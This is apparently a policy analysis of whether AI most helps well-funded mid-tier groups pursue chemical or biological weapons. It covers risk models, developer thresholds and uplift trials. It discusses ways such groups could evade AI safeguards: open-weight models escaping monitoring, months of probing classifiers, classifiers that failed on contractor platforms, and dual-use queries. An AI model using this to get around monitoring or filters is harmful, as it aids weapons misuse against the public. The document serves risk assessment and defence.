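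That is a good argument about novices, but it applies less well to a company with twenty chemists, who would not ask basic questions. The study treats nonstate actors as a single class, along with weaker states, so it does not test the claim about the middle tier. It also lists rare materials, specialised facilities and the recruitment of experts as core barriers to a weapons programme. A middle-tier group can pay for facilities, and an AI adviser might do some of a recruited expert's work, but the materials would still be hard to get.

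### A simple model

A formula makes it easier to see what the two sides disagree about. For each tier:

added risk = number of actors × share with intent × rise in success probability × harm

In this model, a group's chance of success is its resources multiplied by its expertise, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and AI raises only expertise. Multiplying them reflects the premise that neither can replace the other. For example, a group with no resources fails however much it knows.

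*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares AI developers' safety limits using a similar formula: the number of attempts a year times the chance of success times the harm from each success.

The numbers in the following example are invented and describe no particular weapon. "Actors with intent" combines the first two factors in the formula, and each actor makes one attempt.

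| Tier | Resources | Expertise without AI | Expertise with AI | Rise in chance of success | Actors with intent | Added successes | Harm weight | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.0045 | 500 | 2.25 | 1 | 2.25 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 5 | 1.0 | 10 | 10 |
| State | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.0475 | 2 | 0.095 | 10 | 0.95 |

AI raises a middle-tier group's chance of success by 20 percentage points, from 5% to 25%. That is more than four times the rise for a state and more than forty times the rise for a novice. But there are a hundred times as many novices with intent, so AI adds more successful attacks by novices (2.25) than by middle-tier groups (1.0). AI adds more harm through middle-tier groups than through novices only because the harm weights assume that an attack by an organisation does ten times as much damage as one by a novice.

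The ranking also depends on whether uplift means a ratio or a difference. AI makes the novice ten times as likely to succeed, the middle-tier group five times and the state only about 1.06 times. An evaluator who reported only these ratios would conclude that novices gain most, even though a novice with AI help still has only a one in 200 chance of success.

Small changes to the inputs can reverse the result. If novices had resources of 0.05 instead of 0.01, perhaps because they could rent what they now have to own, their added risk would rise to 11.25 and overtake the middle tier's. If an attack by a state did 100 times as much harm as one by a novice, the state's added risk would rise to 9.5, almost level with the middle tier's. But the middle tier would still lead if only two groups had intent instead of five.

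Nobody has measured these numbers. Anterola and colleagues explain that, for biological attacks, researchers cannot observe any of the three terms in their formula, because there have been almost no sophisticated attempts, nobody has seen one succeed from start to finish, and the harm is hypothetical. Experts can refine their estimates, but they have no record of attacks to check them against. The example shows which quantities matter, but it is not evidence that the middle tier is the most dangerous.

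The formula also assumes that AI does not change how many groups try. If AI raised the number of middle-tier groups with intent from five to ten, as well as their chance of success, the added successes would rise from 1.0 to 2.25. Each new group would add its full 25% chance of success, while each existing group would add only the 20-point increase.

### Estimates from cyberattacks

Cybercrime leaves much better data, and researchers have used it to estimate AI's effect on attackers at different levels. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) examines nine kinds of attack, by attackers ranging from amateurs in RAND's OC1 category to top state hackers in OC5. It estimates how AI would change the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes, the chance of success and the damage.

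AI available in late 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest proportional rise was in phishing by OC1 attackers, but Murray and colleagues otherwise found no consistent link between an attacker's level and the benefit from AI. Expected damage fell in the other two scenarios, espionage by OC5 attackers and OC3 ransomware attacks on large companies, partly because the estimators thought AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down.

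Most of these estimates came from an AI model simulating five cybersecurity experts. Nine human experts assessed only one scenario, OC3 ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, and expected a much larger increase in risk than the simulated experts did. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and attribute some of the apparent falls to how the AI model expressed uncertainty.

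These results count against any general rule that AI helps the middle most, but they are weaker evidence about weapons that someone has to manufacture. A phishing attack needs little more than a computer, so the gap in resources between a novice and a criminal group is much smaller than it is for those weapons. In the invented example, the middle tier's large gain depends on its having fifty times the novice's resources. If the two tiers had equal resources, the novice would gain slightly more from AI because it started with less expertise.

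### Groups with money can hire experts

One objection is that a group with money doesn't need AI to get expertise. Aum recruited a trained chemist, Libya bought know-how from Imhausen, and the cartels send experienced cooks wherever they need them. If hiring had already raised a middle-tier group's expertise to 0.4, AI would raise it only to 0.5, and the gain in success would fall from 0.2 to 0.05. The middle tier's added risk would drop from 10 to 2.5, barely above the novices' 2.25.

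Money can also buy practice, which undermines the premise that resources cannot make up for missing expertise. Suppose each attempt at a difficult step has a 10% chance of working. A novice who can afford three attempts has a 27% chance of at least one success, and a group that can afford twenty has an 88% chance. If AI doubles the chance per attempt to 20%, the novice's chance rises to 49% and the group's to 99%. In this case the novice gains about twice as many percentage points, because the group would probably have succeeded without help.

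The reply to the hiring objection is that the right experts are scarce and hard to recruit. Aum could not get the Russian weapons engineers it wanted, and the Islamic State had only a handful of chemical weapons specialists. Money did not help either group much. Leaders who do not understand a field may also hire the wrong person, as Aum did when it put a virologist in charge of work with bacteria.

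The objection is therefore most convincing where skills are common, as with mortars, and much less convincing for skills that few people outside government programmes have ever had. AI may not replace that experience either, but in those cases the group at least lacks skills it has been unable to buy.

An expert and an AI system can also work together. The experts in Bajema and Zarka's study thought AI was most valuable to skilled people who could interpret its results and spot its errors. If a group that had reached 0.4 by hiring could then reach 0.7 by giving its expert an AI system, the gain in success would be 0.15, most of the original 0.2. But Chan and colleagues expect people who already have the relevant expertise to gain mainly speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting rather than a new basic competence, which suggests a smaller gain.

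Repeated attempts help a group only if it can tell what went wrong, and Aum often misread its results. Each attempt also takes time and materials and risks an accident that attracts attention. AI could reduce all of these problems by helping a group learn more from each failure, even if the group would eventually have succeeded without it.

### Using AI well may take expertise

AI models make mistakes, and someone who knows little about a subject may not notice them. Bajema and Zarka write that using the answers safely takes considerable knowledge of the field, and that people who understand AI are rarely on the same team as people who understand laboratory work. Scale AI, a company that helped run the novice study, concluded that risk depends on how well people work with a model as well as on the model's capability.

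If that is right, AI most helps people who already have some relevant knowledge. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with basic university training may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Experts in a neighbouring field could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. Middle-tier groups can usually hire sub-experts of both kinds.

This objection therefore weakens the case for novices more than the case for the middle tier. Suppose novices could use only a third of the help in the invented example, so their expertise rose from 0.05 to 0.2 instead of 0.5. Their added successes would fall from 2.25 to 0.75, and the middle tier would gain the most even without the harm weights. The same reasoning favours states over middle-tier groups, but states have little left to learn from a general adviser. They would benefit more from AI systems built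 on their own secret data, as Bajema and Zarka's experts expected.

AI skills are also easier to hire than weapons expertise. Zhang's scale of skill with AI runs from typing questions into a chatbot, through running and connecting AI models, to altering a model directly and inventing new capabilities. Much of this is ordinary software work, so a company or cartel could hire people to do it without telling them its purpose.

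AI developers are also making their systems easier to use. Chan and colleagues describe a system that plans gene-editing experiments, which junior researchers used to carry out experiments successfully. Junior researchers are not novices, but their success suggests that software can do some of the planning that once needed a senior scientist. As such systems improve, people with partial training will probably be able to use them for difficult work before beginners can. If so, the danger from the middle tier could rise earlier than tests on novices would indicate.

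### Tacit skill may not transfer

Advice does not help people who cannot carry it out. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) distinguishes knowledge from "real uplift", which happens when AI makes an inexperienced person competent at a complex practical task. It describes hands-on skill as one of the main barriers for novices and notes that few public studies have tried to measure real uplift. In a trial that Chan and colleagues cite, AI did not significantly improve 153 novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks.

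The formula can include this objection if expertise equals knowledge × practical skill. Suppose a middle-tier group has knowledge of 0.5 and practical skill of 0.2, which gives the same starting expertise of 0.1. Perfect advice would raise its knowledge to 1 but its expertise only to 0.2. Its gain in success would then be 0.05 instead of 0.2, the same as under the hiring objection.

Anterola and colleagues apply the same logic to a whole project. An attack has several stages, and the chance of completing it is the product of the chances at each stage. AI mainly helps with stages that depend on information, so even a large improvement there adds little to the overall chance if the physical stages remain very unlikely to succeed. They also warn that this calculation can understate the chance of success, because it may include only one way of completing a stage that has several. A group with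 money can try several ways at once, which a lone attacker usually cannot.

The main reply is that middle-tier groups already have trained people. An industrial chemist knows how to work in a laboratory and what a failed reaction looks like, but not the particular problems of making a weapon, so AI would have to supply only that knowledge. The reply is strongest when a group's existing skills are close to the ones it needs. A cartel cook's experience would carry over to some chemical work but hardly at all to biology, and the case of Aum's virologist shows that skills can fail to transfer even between neighbouring specialities.

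AI may also help people learn skills faster. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) relays a warning from CNAS that AI could help nonstate groups acquire biological agents faster by troubleshooting failed experiments. People with premises where they can practise for months are best placed to use such help. But troubleshooting depends on an accurate description of the problem, and inexperienced people often do not know which details matter.

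Automation is another way to make up for missing skill. Chan and colleagues report that a laboratory robot assembled DNA correctly by following AI-written instructions, and that another robotic system grew cells about as well as people did by hand. If machines can do more of the delicate work, groups with money will be able to buy some of what now takes years of training, so they will gain more than novices. None of these systems has been shown to be capable of completing a weapons project. Anterola and colleagues treat the physical barriers as real for now but expect them to weaken, so they want evaluators to keep checking them.

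### More staff means more leaks

A lone attacker can keep a secret more easily than an organisation can. Suppose each person in a project has a 5% chance of exposing it, independently of the others. A lone attacker would stay hidden 95% of the time, but a twenty-person project would stay hidden only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). The middle tier's gain in success would shrink from 0.2 to about 0.07, and its added risk from 10 to about 3.6. Its added risk would still exceed the novices', but by a much smaller margin.

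But many of the people involved may not know what they are working on, as with the suppliers to Khan and Imhausen. Dividing the work this way also keeps specialists from learning from one another, but an AI system could reduce that problem by giving separate teams the same advice without their having to meet.

AI might also let a group work with fewer people. If it cut the project from twenty people to ten, the chance of staying hidden would rise from 36% to 60%, even if nobody became more skilled. The group would mainly need fewer advisers and planners, since it would still need people to run equipment and move goods.

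The most important reply is that to hire an expert, a group has to approach someone who may refuse or go to the police, whereas it can ask an AI model without telling another person.

That weakens the hiring objection, which compares AI with a recruit who carries no risk. Suppose that recruiting an expert raises the group's expertise to 0.4 but has a 50% chance of exposing the project. The group's chance of success is then 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10%. With AI instead of the recruit, and no risk of exposure, it is 25%. AI adds 15 percentage points, three times as much as in the version that ignored exposure.

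But asking an AI model carries some risk too. A developer that runs its own model can watch for suspicious requests, keep records and close accounts. If this monitoring gave the group a 20% chance of being exposed, its chance of success would fall from 25% to 20%, and the advantage of using AI over hiring would fall to 10 percentage points. Monitoring could therefore reduce the danger even if it caught only a minority of dangerous users.

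Monitoring does not work once a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone who downloads them can use the model in private. Zhang cites an estimate that these open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones by six months to a year. Middle-tier groups can often wait that long, so they could accept the delay in return for secrecy.

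## How AI developers' risk thresholds describe these actors

How closely a developer guards a model depends partly on its risk thresholds, the levels of capability that call for stronger safeguards. A threshold for chemical or biological weapons usually specifies who the model would be helping and what kind of weapon they would be making. These thresholds tend to cover either beginners making existing weapons or experts making new ones. Aum Shinrikyo and the Islamic State had money, some trained staff and an interest in existing weapons, so they fit neither category well.

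### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes its risk thresholds in a voluntary framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Two of them concern chemical and biological weapons. The lower one, CB-1, covers AI that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain, and then use, known weapons of these kinds that could do catastrophic damage. Its example of a basic background is an undergraduate degree in science or engineering.

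Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the actor in CB-1 in nearly the same words, under a threshold called CBRN-3 that also covered radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic explained the narrower focus in February 2026 in its first Risk Report, a review of the dangers its models pose. It said that knowledge can greatly speed up work on chemical and biological weapons, whereas access to materials is the bigger obstacle to radiological and nuclear ones.

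Anthropic has rewritten the higher threshold, now called CB-2, much more heavily.

| Version | Actor | What the AI must be able to do | Weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1, March 2025 (as CBRN-4) | Moderately resourced state programmes with expert teams | Substantially uplift development, for example through novel designs, faster existing processes or much lower technical barriers | Any CBRN weapon |
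| 3.0, February 2026 | Threat actors, for example moderately resourced expert-backed teams | Significantly help them make or obtain a weapon and deploy it | Chemical or biological, with potential damage far beyond that of COVID-19 |
| 3.3, May 2026 (kept in 3.4, July 2026) | A well-resourced team | Functionally substitute for scarce world-leading specialists, from design to deployment | Novel chemical or biological, with potential consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19 |

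In 2025 the threshold covered only governments, which excluded even rich cults and companies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the word "state", which in principle included the middle tier, but it also restricted the threshold to weapons far more destructive than any such group has made. Governments were still prominent in Anthropic's thinking. The February Risk Report concentrated on "moderately well-resourced programs" and cited a US State Department report as evidence that secret ones exist. Anthropic planned to consider smaller groups, including individuals, once AI became capable enough to make a threat from them plausible.

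A footnote in the May 2026 version describes the team in more detail, giving the example of "a program with millions of dollars available" and support from recent PhDs from leading international programmes. Anthropic adds that it has in mind teams realistic for real-world attackers. This is the closest any of the three versions comes to describing the middle tier. Aum was richer than the team in the footnote, but its chief chemist had no PhD. A biotechnology company could easily match the description, while a militia would have trouble finding the PhDs.

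### From "significantly help" to "functionally substitute"

The May version also changed what the AI must contribute. It must now let the team complete a whole project that would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of top specialists, perhaps a few hundred. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

Suppose a team needs six years to develop a weapon with a leading specialist on staff, and could never finish without one. An AI system that cut this to three years would help significantly, but it would not be a substitute for the specialist, because the team would still need one. A system that let the team finish in six years without the specialist would be a substitute, even though it saved no time.

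Anthropic regards the new wording as a clarification of what it had always meant. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, which reports the model's safety tests, Anthropic printed the old and new versions side by side and wrote that its past arguments for why a model had not crossed the old threshold would also apply to the new one. The February Risk Report gives this reading some support, because it had already compared the AI's role to that of a team of world-class experts. The rewrite also made the threshold easier to cross in one respect, since a weapon on the scale of COVID-19 now qualifies and previously it had to be far worse.

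The other reading is that Anthropic raised its threshold. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes the change under the heading of "the thresholds that moved". According to that article, Anthropic acknowledged in its August 2026 Risk Report that its models may give relevant threat actors significant uplift, but concluded that they do not meet the new threshold. Anthropic had judged Mythos 5 similarly, saying it thought the model could significantly uplift well-resourced groups if they had access to it without safeguards. Under February's wording, significant help to such a group would have met the threshold if the weapon was destructive enough.

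The wording on the kind of help required supports the critics. Anthropic's assurance covers earlier models that had not reached the old threshold, but not a later model that might have reached the old threshold and falls short of the new one. In 2025 Anthropic counted "substantially accelerating existing processes" as a form of uplift that could cross the threshold, and the current text has no equivalent. Yet in the Opus 4.8 system card, the company admits it is uncertain how far the model might speed up weapons work by people who already have expertise. Because the damage requirement moved the other way, the wording alone doesn't show whether the threshold as a whole is now harder to cross.

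A separate criticism applies to any threshold that describes a finished weapons project. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that no developer can ethically test whether its model would let a team build and deploy a biological weapon. The developer needs evidence about every stage to conclude that a model has crossed the threshold, but one missing or uncertain stage is enough to conclude that it hasn't, so even an honest evaluator will lean towards "not crossed". Anthropic (2026) acknowledged a related problem when it announced version 3.0. Preset capability levels had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected, because models passed most quick tests but the results didn't prove that the risk was high.

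The essay proposes warning levels below the main thresholds, based on things a developer can measure, such as how quickly people complete tasks in a trial or how much they have to correct the model. Such levels would show when a model speeds up a team's work, even if the team still needs its specialist. The essay does not claim the expertise to set these levels, and a badly chosen one could restrict legitimate research with little gain in safety. The essay also notes that Anthropic added protections for Mythos 5 without finding that it had crossed CB-2. A developer can always do more than its thresholds require, but outsiders cannot hold it to protections it has not committed to.

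For the middle tier, it makes sense to measure whether AI can replace a scarce specialist, since Aum and the Islamic State were both short of the specialists they needed. But both groups were working on known agents, and CB-2 covers only novel weapons.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has two levels for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the "High" level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, much as Anthropic does in CB-1. A model reaches the "Critical" level if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat. Anthropic's thresholds also pair novices with known threats and experts with novel ones, but OpenAI's expert need not have a team or any money.

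A model can also meet the "Critical" level under an alternative test that assumes no particular actor: someone can connect the model to laboratory equipment and have it carry out the full engineering or synthesis of a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention. Regulated threats include known ones, so the test would cover a company or cult with its own automated laboratory. It would not cover the more likely case of a model that advises a group's human staff.

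Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, used similar pairings, with one level for non-experts developing known biological threats and another for experts developing novel ones. It has since replaced them with a single level for CBRN weapons, which refers to "low to medium resourced actors" and to harm on a severe scale. A middle-tier group with a known weapon fits this description, unless its resources count as more than medium. But uplift for a student would be weak evidence of uplift for twenty industrial chemists, and the framework's text does not require separate results for each.

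Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 came closer than the others to covering the missing combination of skilled people and existing weapons. One outcome it sought to prevent was highly skilled people making high-impact biological weapons equivalent to known agents, which it listed separately from novel weapons. This shows that a developer can write a threshold for that combination. However, the entry covered only biological weapons, and for chemical weapons the framework concentrated on people of low or moderate skill.

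### What the EU code and California law require

Governments have begun to require developers to have frameworks of this kind, but they mostly leave the choice of actor to the developer. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers of the most capable models who sign its safety chapter must always assess the risk of CBRN attacks, including the risk that a model would significantly lower the barriers for malicious actors or significantly increase the impact they could achieve. The wording about barriers fits beginners best, but the wording about impact covers the middle tier without naming it, since a group that already has a laboratory and chemists might gain mainly in impact.

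The code is more specific about theft. Signatories must list the threat actors their security is meant to stop, including outside nonstate groups and insiders, but they have no similar duty to list the kinds of group that might misuse a model as customers.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework explaining how they set and apply thresholds for catastrophic risk. Under the law, such a risk must involve an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. One route the law lists is a model providing "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon. The phrase sets a level of help regardless of who receives it, so help to a cartel counts the same as help to a student.

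California's definition also requires much less harm than Anthropic's policy does. The injuries from the Tokyo subway attack would probably be enough to meet it. Anthropic's policy uses "catastrophic" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and the company handles legal definitions like California's in separate compliance documents. A chemical attack by a middle-tier group could therefore be a catastrophe under state law and still fall below both CB-1 and CB-2.

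### A combination without a threshold

Anthropic's two thresholds leave two of the four possible combinations of actor and weapon without a threshold of their own.

| | Known weapon | Novel weapon |
|---|---|---|
| People with basic technical training | CB-1 | None |
| Well-resourced team | None | CB-2 |

The lack of a threshold for beginners developing novel weapons matters little, because a model that could guide science graduates through inventing a new weapon could almost certainly do the same for a well-funded team with PhDs, and so would cross CB-2 anyway.

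The gap for well-resourced teams seeking known weapons is harder to dismiss. A model can help skilled people without helping beginners, so tests on beginners could show little uplift even if the model had solved an experienced chemist's problem. Aum's sarin and the Islamic State's mustard gas, the cases with the most historical support, also fall into this gap.

The size of the gap depends on how one reads CB-1. Its text refers to "groups" and sets no limit on their wealth, so it would cover a rich cartel whose staff had only basic training. But the February Risk Report describes these attackers as individuals or small groups with limited resources. On either reading, a team with both money and advanced training falls outside CB-1. The earlier Anthropic threshold that Zhang describes, for funded attackers without specialist knowledge, matched much of the middle tier more closely.

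In 2025, Anthropic justified the lower threshold by the large number of people who might become able to cause such harm. Well-resourced teams are far fewer, and some could make a known weapon without AI. Novel weapons could also be worse than anything in history. These are good reasons to prioritize the other two combinations, but they do not show that AI would add little to a group like Aum.

### Whether the other safeguards cover it

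Safeguards can still protect against an actor that no threshold describes. Anthropic already treats its strongest models as having CB-1 capabilities and protects them with safeguards it calls ASL-3. These include classifiers, which are separate AI systems that read conversations and block dangerous ones. Classifiers apply to ordinary users regardless of wealth or training, so a question about a known biological weapon should face the same classifiers whether a student or a company asks it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic has committed to at least this level of protection at both of its chemical and biological thresholds.

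The two thresholds call for safeguards of different strength. For CB-1, Anthropic recommends that developers be able to argue convincingly that individuals and "relatively small teams" will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe. It recommends safeguards that would also hold against well-resourced and well-staffed attackers, who can spend months looking for a way past the classifiers or try to steal the model, only for CB-2. It says it cannot promise to meet the CB-2 recommendation unless other developers do the same. A well-resourced team seeking a known weapon therefore faces safeguards whose stated purpose is to stop weaker opponents.

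Protection against theft is better matched to the middle tier. Under the 2025 policy, the ASL-3 security standard covered terrorist organisations, organised cybercriminals and corporate espionage teams. It excluded about ten nonstate groups that have state-level resources or backing and can develop new methods of attack, on the grounds that further tests should confirm that the model would add little to the harm they could do. That assumption is reasonable for elite hackers who want to break into computers, but less safe for weapons, which require different skills.

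Developers have sometimes applied much broader protection to biology. Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model with almost all biology queries blocked, partly because sophisticated actors can make dangerous work look like ordinary research, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. Such a broad block protects against companies and cults as well as beginners, but it also shuts out legitimate biologists, so developers are unlikely to keep it for long. The Next Web reports that Anthropic has since loosened the biology safeguards on one of its public models.

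Chemical weapons get less attention, although they are the ones middle-tier groups have managed to make. Anthropic gives priority to biological agents that could cause a pandemic, arguing in the February Risk Report that chemical attackers would probably need many smaller attacks to reach a catastrophic scale, which would give the authorities chances to catch them. The Opus 4.8 system card describes classifiers that block high-priority chemical weapons content with no legitimate use, and more general monitoring for chemical risks. Many of an industrial chemist's questions would be dual-use, so a malicious company would depend less on questions the classifiers are designed to block. For such companies, monitoring and customer checks matter more than the threshold.

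Safeguards can also fail to run. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 Anthropic's biological classifiers did not work on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test its models. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and many of the firms that hired them had no screening that could stop even a CB-1 attacker. Anthropic's later review found no clearly concerning misuse, but the company also concluded that a threat actor could probably have got a job with one of these firms. An organisation with many recruits could exploit this more easily than a lone attacker.

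## What uplift tests show for skilled teams, and what they miss

An uplift trial gives people a task, lets some of them use an AI model, and compares their work with that of the others. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes several trials in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Biodefense experts graded the plans, and those written with Claude Opus 4 scored much higher and had substantially fewer critical failures.

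Those trials concerned people with no specialist training. Middle-tier groups can hire trained chemists and biologists, so testers need to measure how much a model adds to a trained person's work. The closest published tests are in Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The two share the same underlying model, but Fable is open to everyone and blocks high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has fewer restrictions and is available only to vetted partners. Participants in the weapons tests used an early version with its safeguards removed, so the results show more capability than an ordinary customer would have access to.

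### Six biologists and a crop disease

The strongest evidence that Mythos 5 might have reached CB-2, the threshold for replacing scarce specialists, came from a defensive exercise. Six biologists with PhDs each worked with a specialist in AI models for 16 hours to design a complete strategy for protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and two of those were among the world's leading experts in the field. The other three were general microbiologists. Independent experts graded the strategies.

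Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, or 72.5 on average. The teams' sixteen hours equal two ordinary working days, so if the graders were right, AI made them about 36 times as fast.

Anthropic took the ranking as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. That would matter a lot to the middle tier, because a company or a cult can hire a microbiologist much more easily than a leading authority on one organism. An adviser that closed such gaps in expertise might have helped Aum Shinrikyo, whose virologist had to work with bacteria.

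Six teams are too few to show that generalists do better with the model. If specialist training made no difference, generalists would still take the top two places one time in five by luck. The ranking also can't rule out that specialists usually keep an advantage.

Every team also had the model, so nobody knows how the two groups would have compared without it. The average scores below are invented to show why this matters.

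| Team | Case A, without AI | Case A, with AI | Case B, without AI | Case B, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalists | 20 | 80 | 50 | 80 |
| Specialists | 50 | 80 | 50 | 80 |

In case A, the model closed a gap between the groups. In case B, it helped everyone equally, and there was no gap to close because the task never needed a specialist. The exercise measured only scores with AI, which are the same in both cases. The graders' time estimates suggest that the model helped a lot, but it did so in both cases.

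### Small teams and chemists planning weapons

Anthropic also ran two trials in which trained people worked on weapons scenarios, on paper only. In one, five teams of three developed a catastrophic biological scenario. Each team had a biologist with a PhD, a person with operational expertise and an experienced user of AI models, roughly the core staff a well-funded group might assemble. The teams reported moderate to high uplift across most stages of the project. But all five settled on the same broad approach, and reviewers who tested the plans found critical gaps in every one.

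The company does not describe any teams that did the same work without the model, so "uplift" here means the participants' own estimate of how much the model helped them. People can overestimate or underestimate this. Someone new to a field may overestimate it by crediting the model with facts they could have found with an hour of searching, or by failing to notice that its advice was wrong.

The other trial did have a comparison group, with seven PhD chemists using the model and three using only the internet. Each worked independently on a scenario involving a novel chemical weapon, and external experts graded their work. The chemists were not weapons specialists, so they were the kind of sub-experts a middle-tier group can hire. Overall uplift clustered at "moderate", a level at which participants felt the model had made up for expertise they lacked. Anthropic reports significant uplift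 over the internet-only group but gives no scores for either group.

With only three people in the comparison group, one unusually good or bad chemist could change the result. A trial of seven against three has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference exceeds about two standard deviations, roughly the gap between an average performer and one in the top 2%. The trial would often have missed a smaller effect from the model.

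The chemists' plans looked plausible but depended on untested physical assumptions. The model could not solve the problems of producing at scale, and its procedures for doing so were so general that only trained chemists could have carried them out. Aum also got stuck on production, after its chemists had succeeded in the laboratory. A group with a factory and experienced process engineers might fill these gaps itself, but the trial included nobody with that background.

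Participants also found that the model made arithmetic errors, gave different estimates when asked the same question again, and lost track of constraints during long sessions. Its early plans were too optimistic. Worst of all for an inexperienced user, it presented numbers with equal confidence whether it had found them in a source, estimated them or made them up. The only way to tell which numbers were sound was to work them out again independently.

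### Why Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be below CB-2

In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) judged that its best model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not yet help well-resourced actors produce novel chemical or biological weapons. Four months later, the company thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could help such actors significantly. It expected the model to speed up expert teams and "materially increase their chances of success". It still concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of the CB-2 threshold, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

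The two conclusions are compatible because CB-2 concerns whether a model can replace a scarce specialist. Anthropic gave two main reasons to think Mythos 5 could not. The model recombined published knowledge well but rarely produced anything reviewers considered new, and its designs were often needlessly complicated. Its strategic judgement was also poor. It tended to follow whatever approach the user proposed, sometimes even after identifying a flaw in the plan, and it did not account for how errors add up over a long project.

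The second weakness can make a project fail even if most of the advice is good. Suppose an AI-assisted plan contains ten serious errors, any one of which would ruin the project. A team with a 95% chance of catching each error ends up with a sound plan about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). With a 70% chance of catching each one, it does so only about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰). Leading specialists are valuable partly because they catch errors that others miss.

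Anthropic's first broader argument was that AI systems usually do worse in real work than on tidy tests, a pattern the company knows best from software and expects to find in biology. Its second was that getting the best from a model takes scientific expertise, skill with AI and repeated attempts. The first applies to any user, but the second is less reassuring about a well-funded group, which can hire both kinds of expert and keep trying for months.

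Anthropic also could not test whether the model's biological designs would work, so the graders could only judge whether the plans looked right. They could have missed hidden errors or wrongly marked down unfamiliar ideas.

Although the company rated the model below CB-2, it thought the model might already be able to replace a world-class expert in a few areas, and it added filters to Fable 5 that restrict help with frontier research in biology. It estimated that a highly sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of getting the unrestricted biological capabilities, for example by stealing the model. It made no such estimate for companies or criminal groups.

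### The verdicts from July to November

Anthropic released several more models over the next five months and reached the same conclusion each time. In July, it judged that Claude Opus 5 posed no higher chemical and biological risk than Mythos 5.

| Model | Month of verdict, 2026 | Anthropic's judgement on novel weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | February | Could not yet help well-resourced actors |
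| Mythos 5 | June | Below CB-2, but able to help them significantly |
| Opus 5 | July | Below CB-2, no riskier than Mythos 5 |
| Mythos 5.1 | September | Below CB-2, with some uncertainty |
| Opus 5.5 | September | Below CB-2, only modestly different from Mythos 5.1 |
| Mythos 5.2 | November | Below CB-2 |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 contains the fullest evidence after June. Frontier Design Group, which ran the crop-disease exercise, repeated it with five biologists, two of them specialists. This time the specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell specialist submissions from generalist ones, and the best generalist team outscored one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants said they could not have done the task without the model.

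Frontier Design Group and Anthropic concluded that generalists had largely closed the expertise gap, while specialists kept a modest edge because they noticed small technical problems and could steer the model towards alternatives. In one case, specialists spotted a trade-off that the model had not mentioned. This result is more believable than June's, in which generalists seemed to come out ahead. Both exercises were small, but together they suggest that a general biologist with the model's help can write a plan nearly as good as a specialist's. Neither exercise included teams without AI, so neither measured how large the gap was to begin with.

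Expert reviewers disagreed more about Mythos 5.1. They rated its help on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). Two of the chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. The biology experts' median score was 2, which means the help saves an expert meaningful time. No expert had yet given any model a 4.

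Anthropic also asked some of its science fellows to attempt a design using similar instructions. The model contributed a lot to their work, but reviewers rated the plans only marginally feasible, and the fellows said they needed their own subject knowledge to ask useful questions.

The company listed two weaknesses beyond the two that had kept Mythos 5 below the threshold. The new model almost never invented citations but sometimes misreported what a paper had found, a mistake that only someone familiar with the field would catch. It also produced plans that ignored limits the user had set, such as having little laboratory space or few staff. This second weakness is directly relevant to the middle tier, whose resources are large but finite. A group that followed such a plan could waste a lot of money before discovering that it needed more space.

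Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported later in September that the newer model had not improved on several of these weaknesses.

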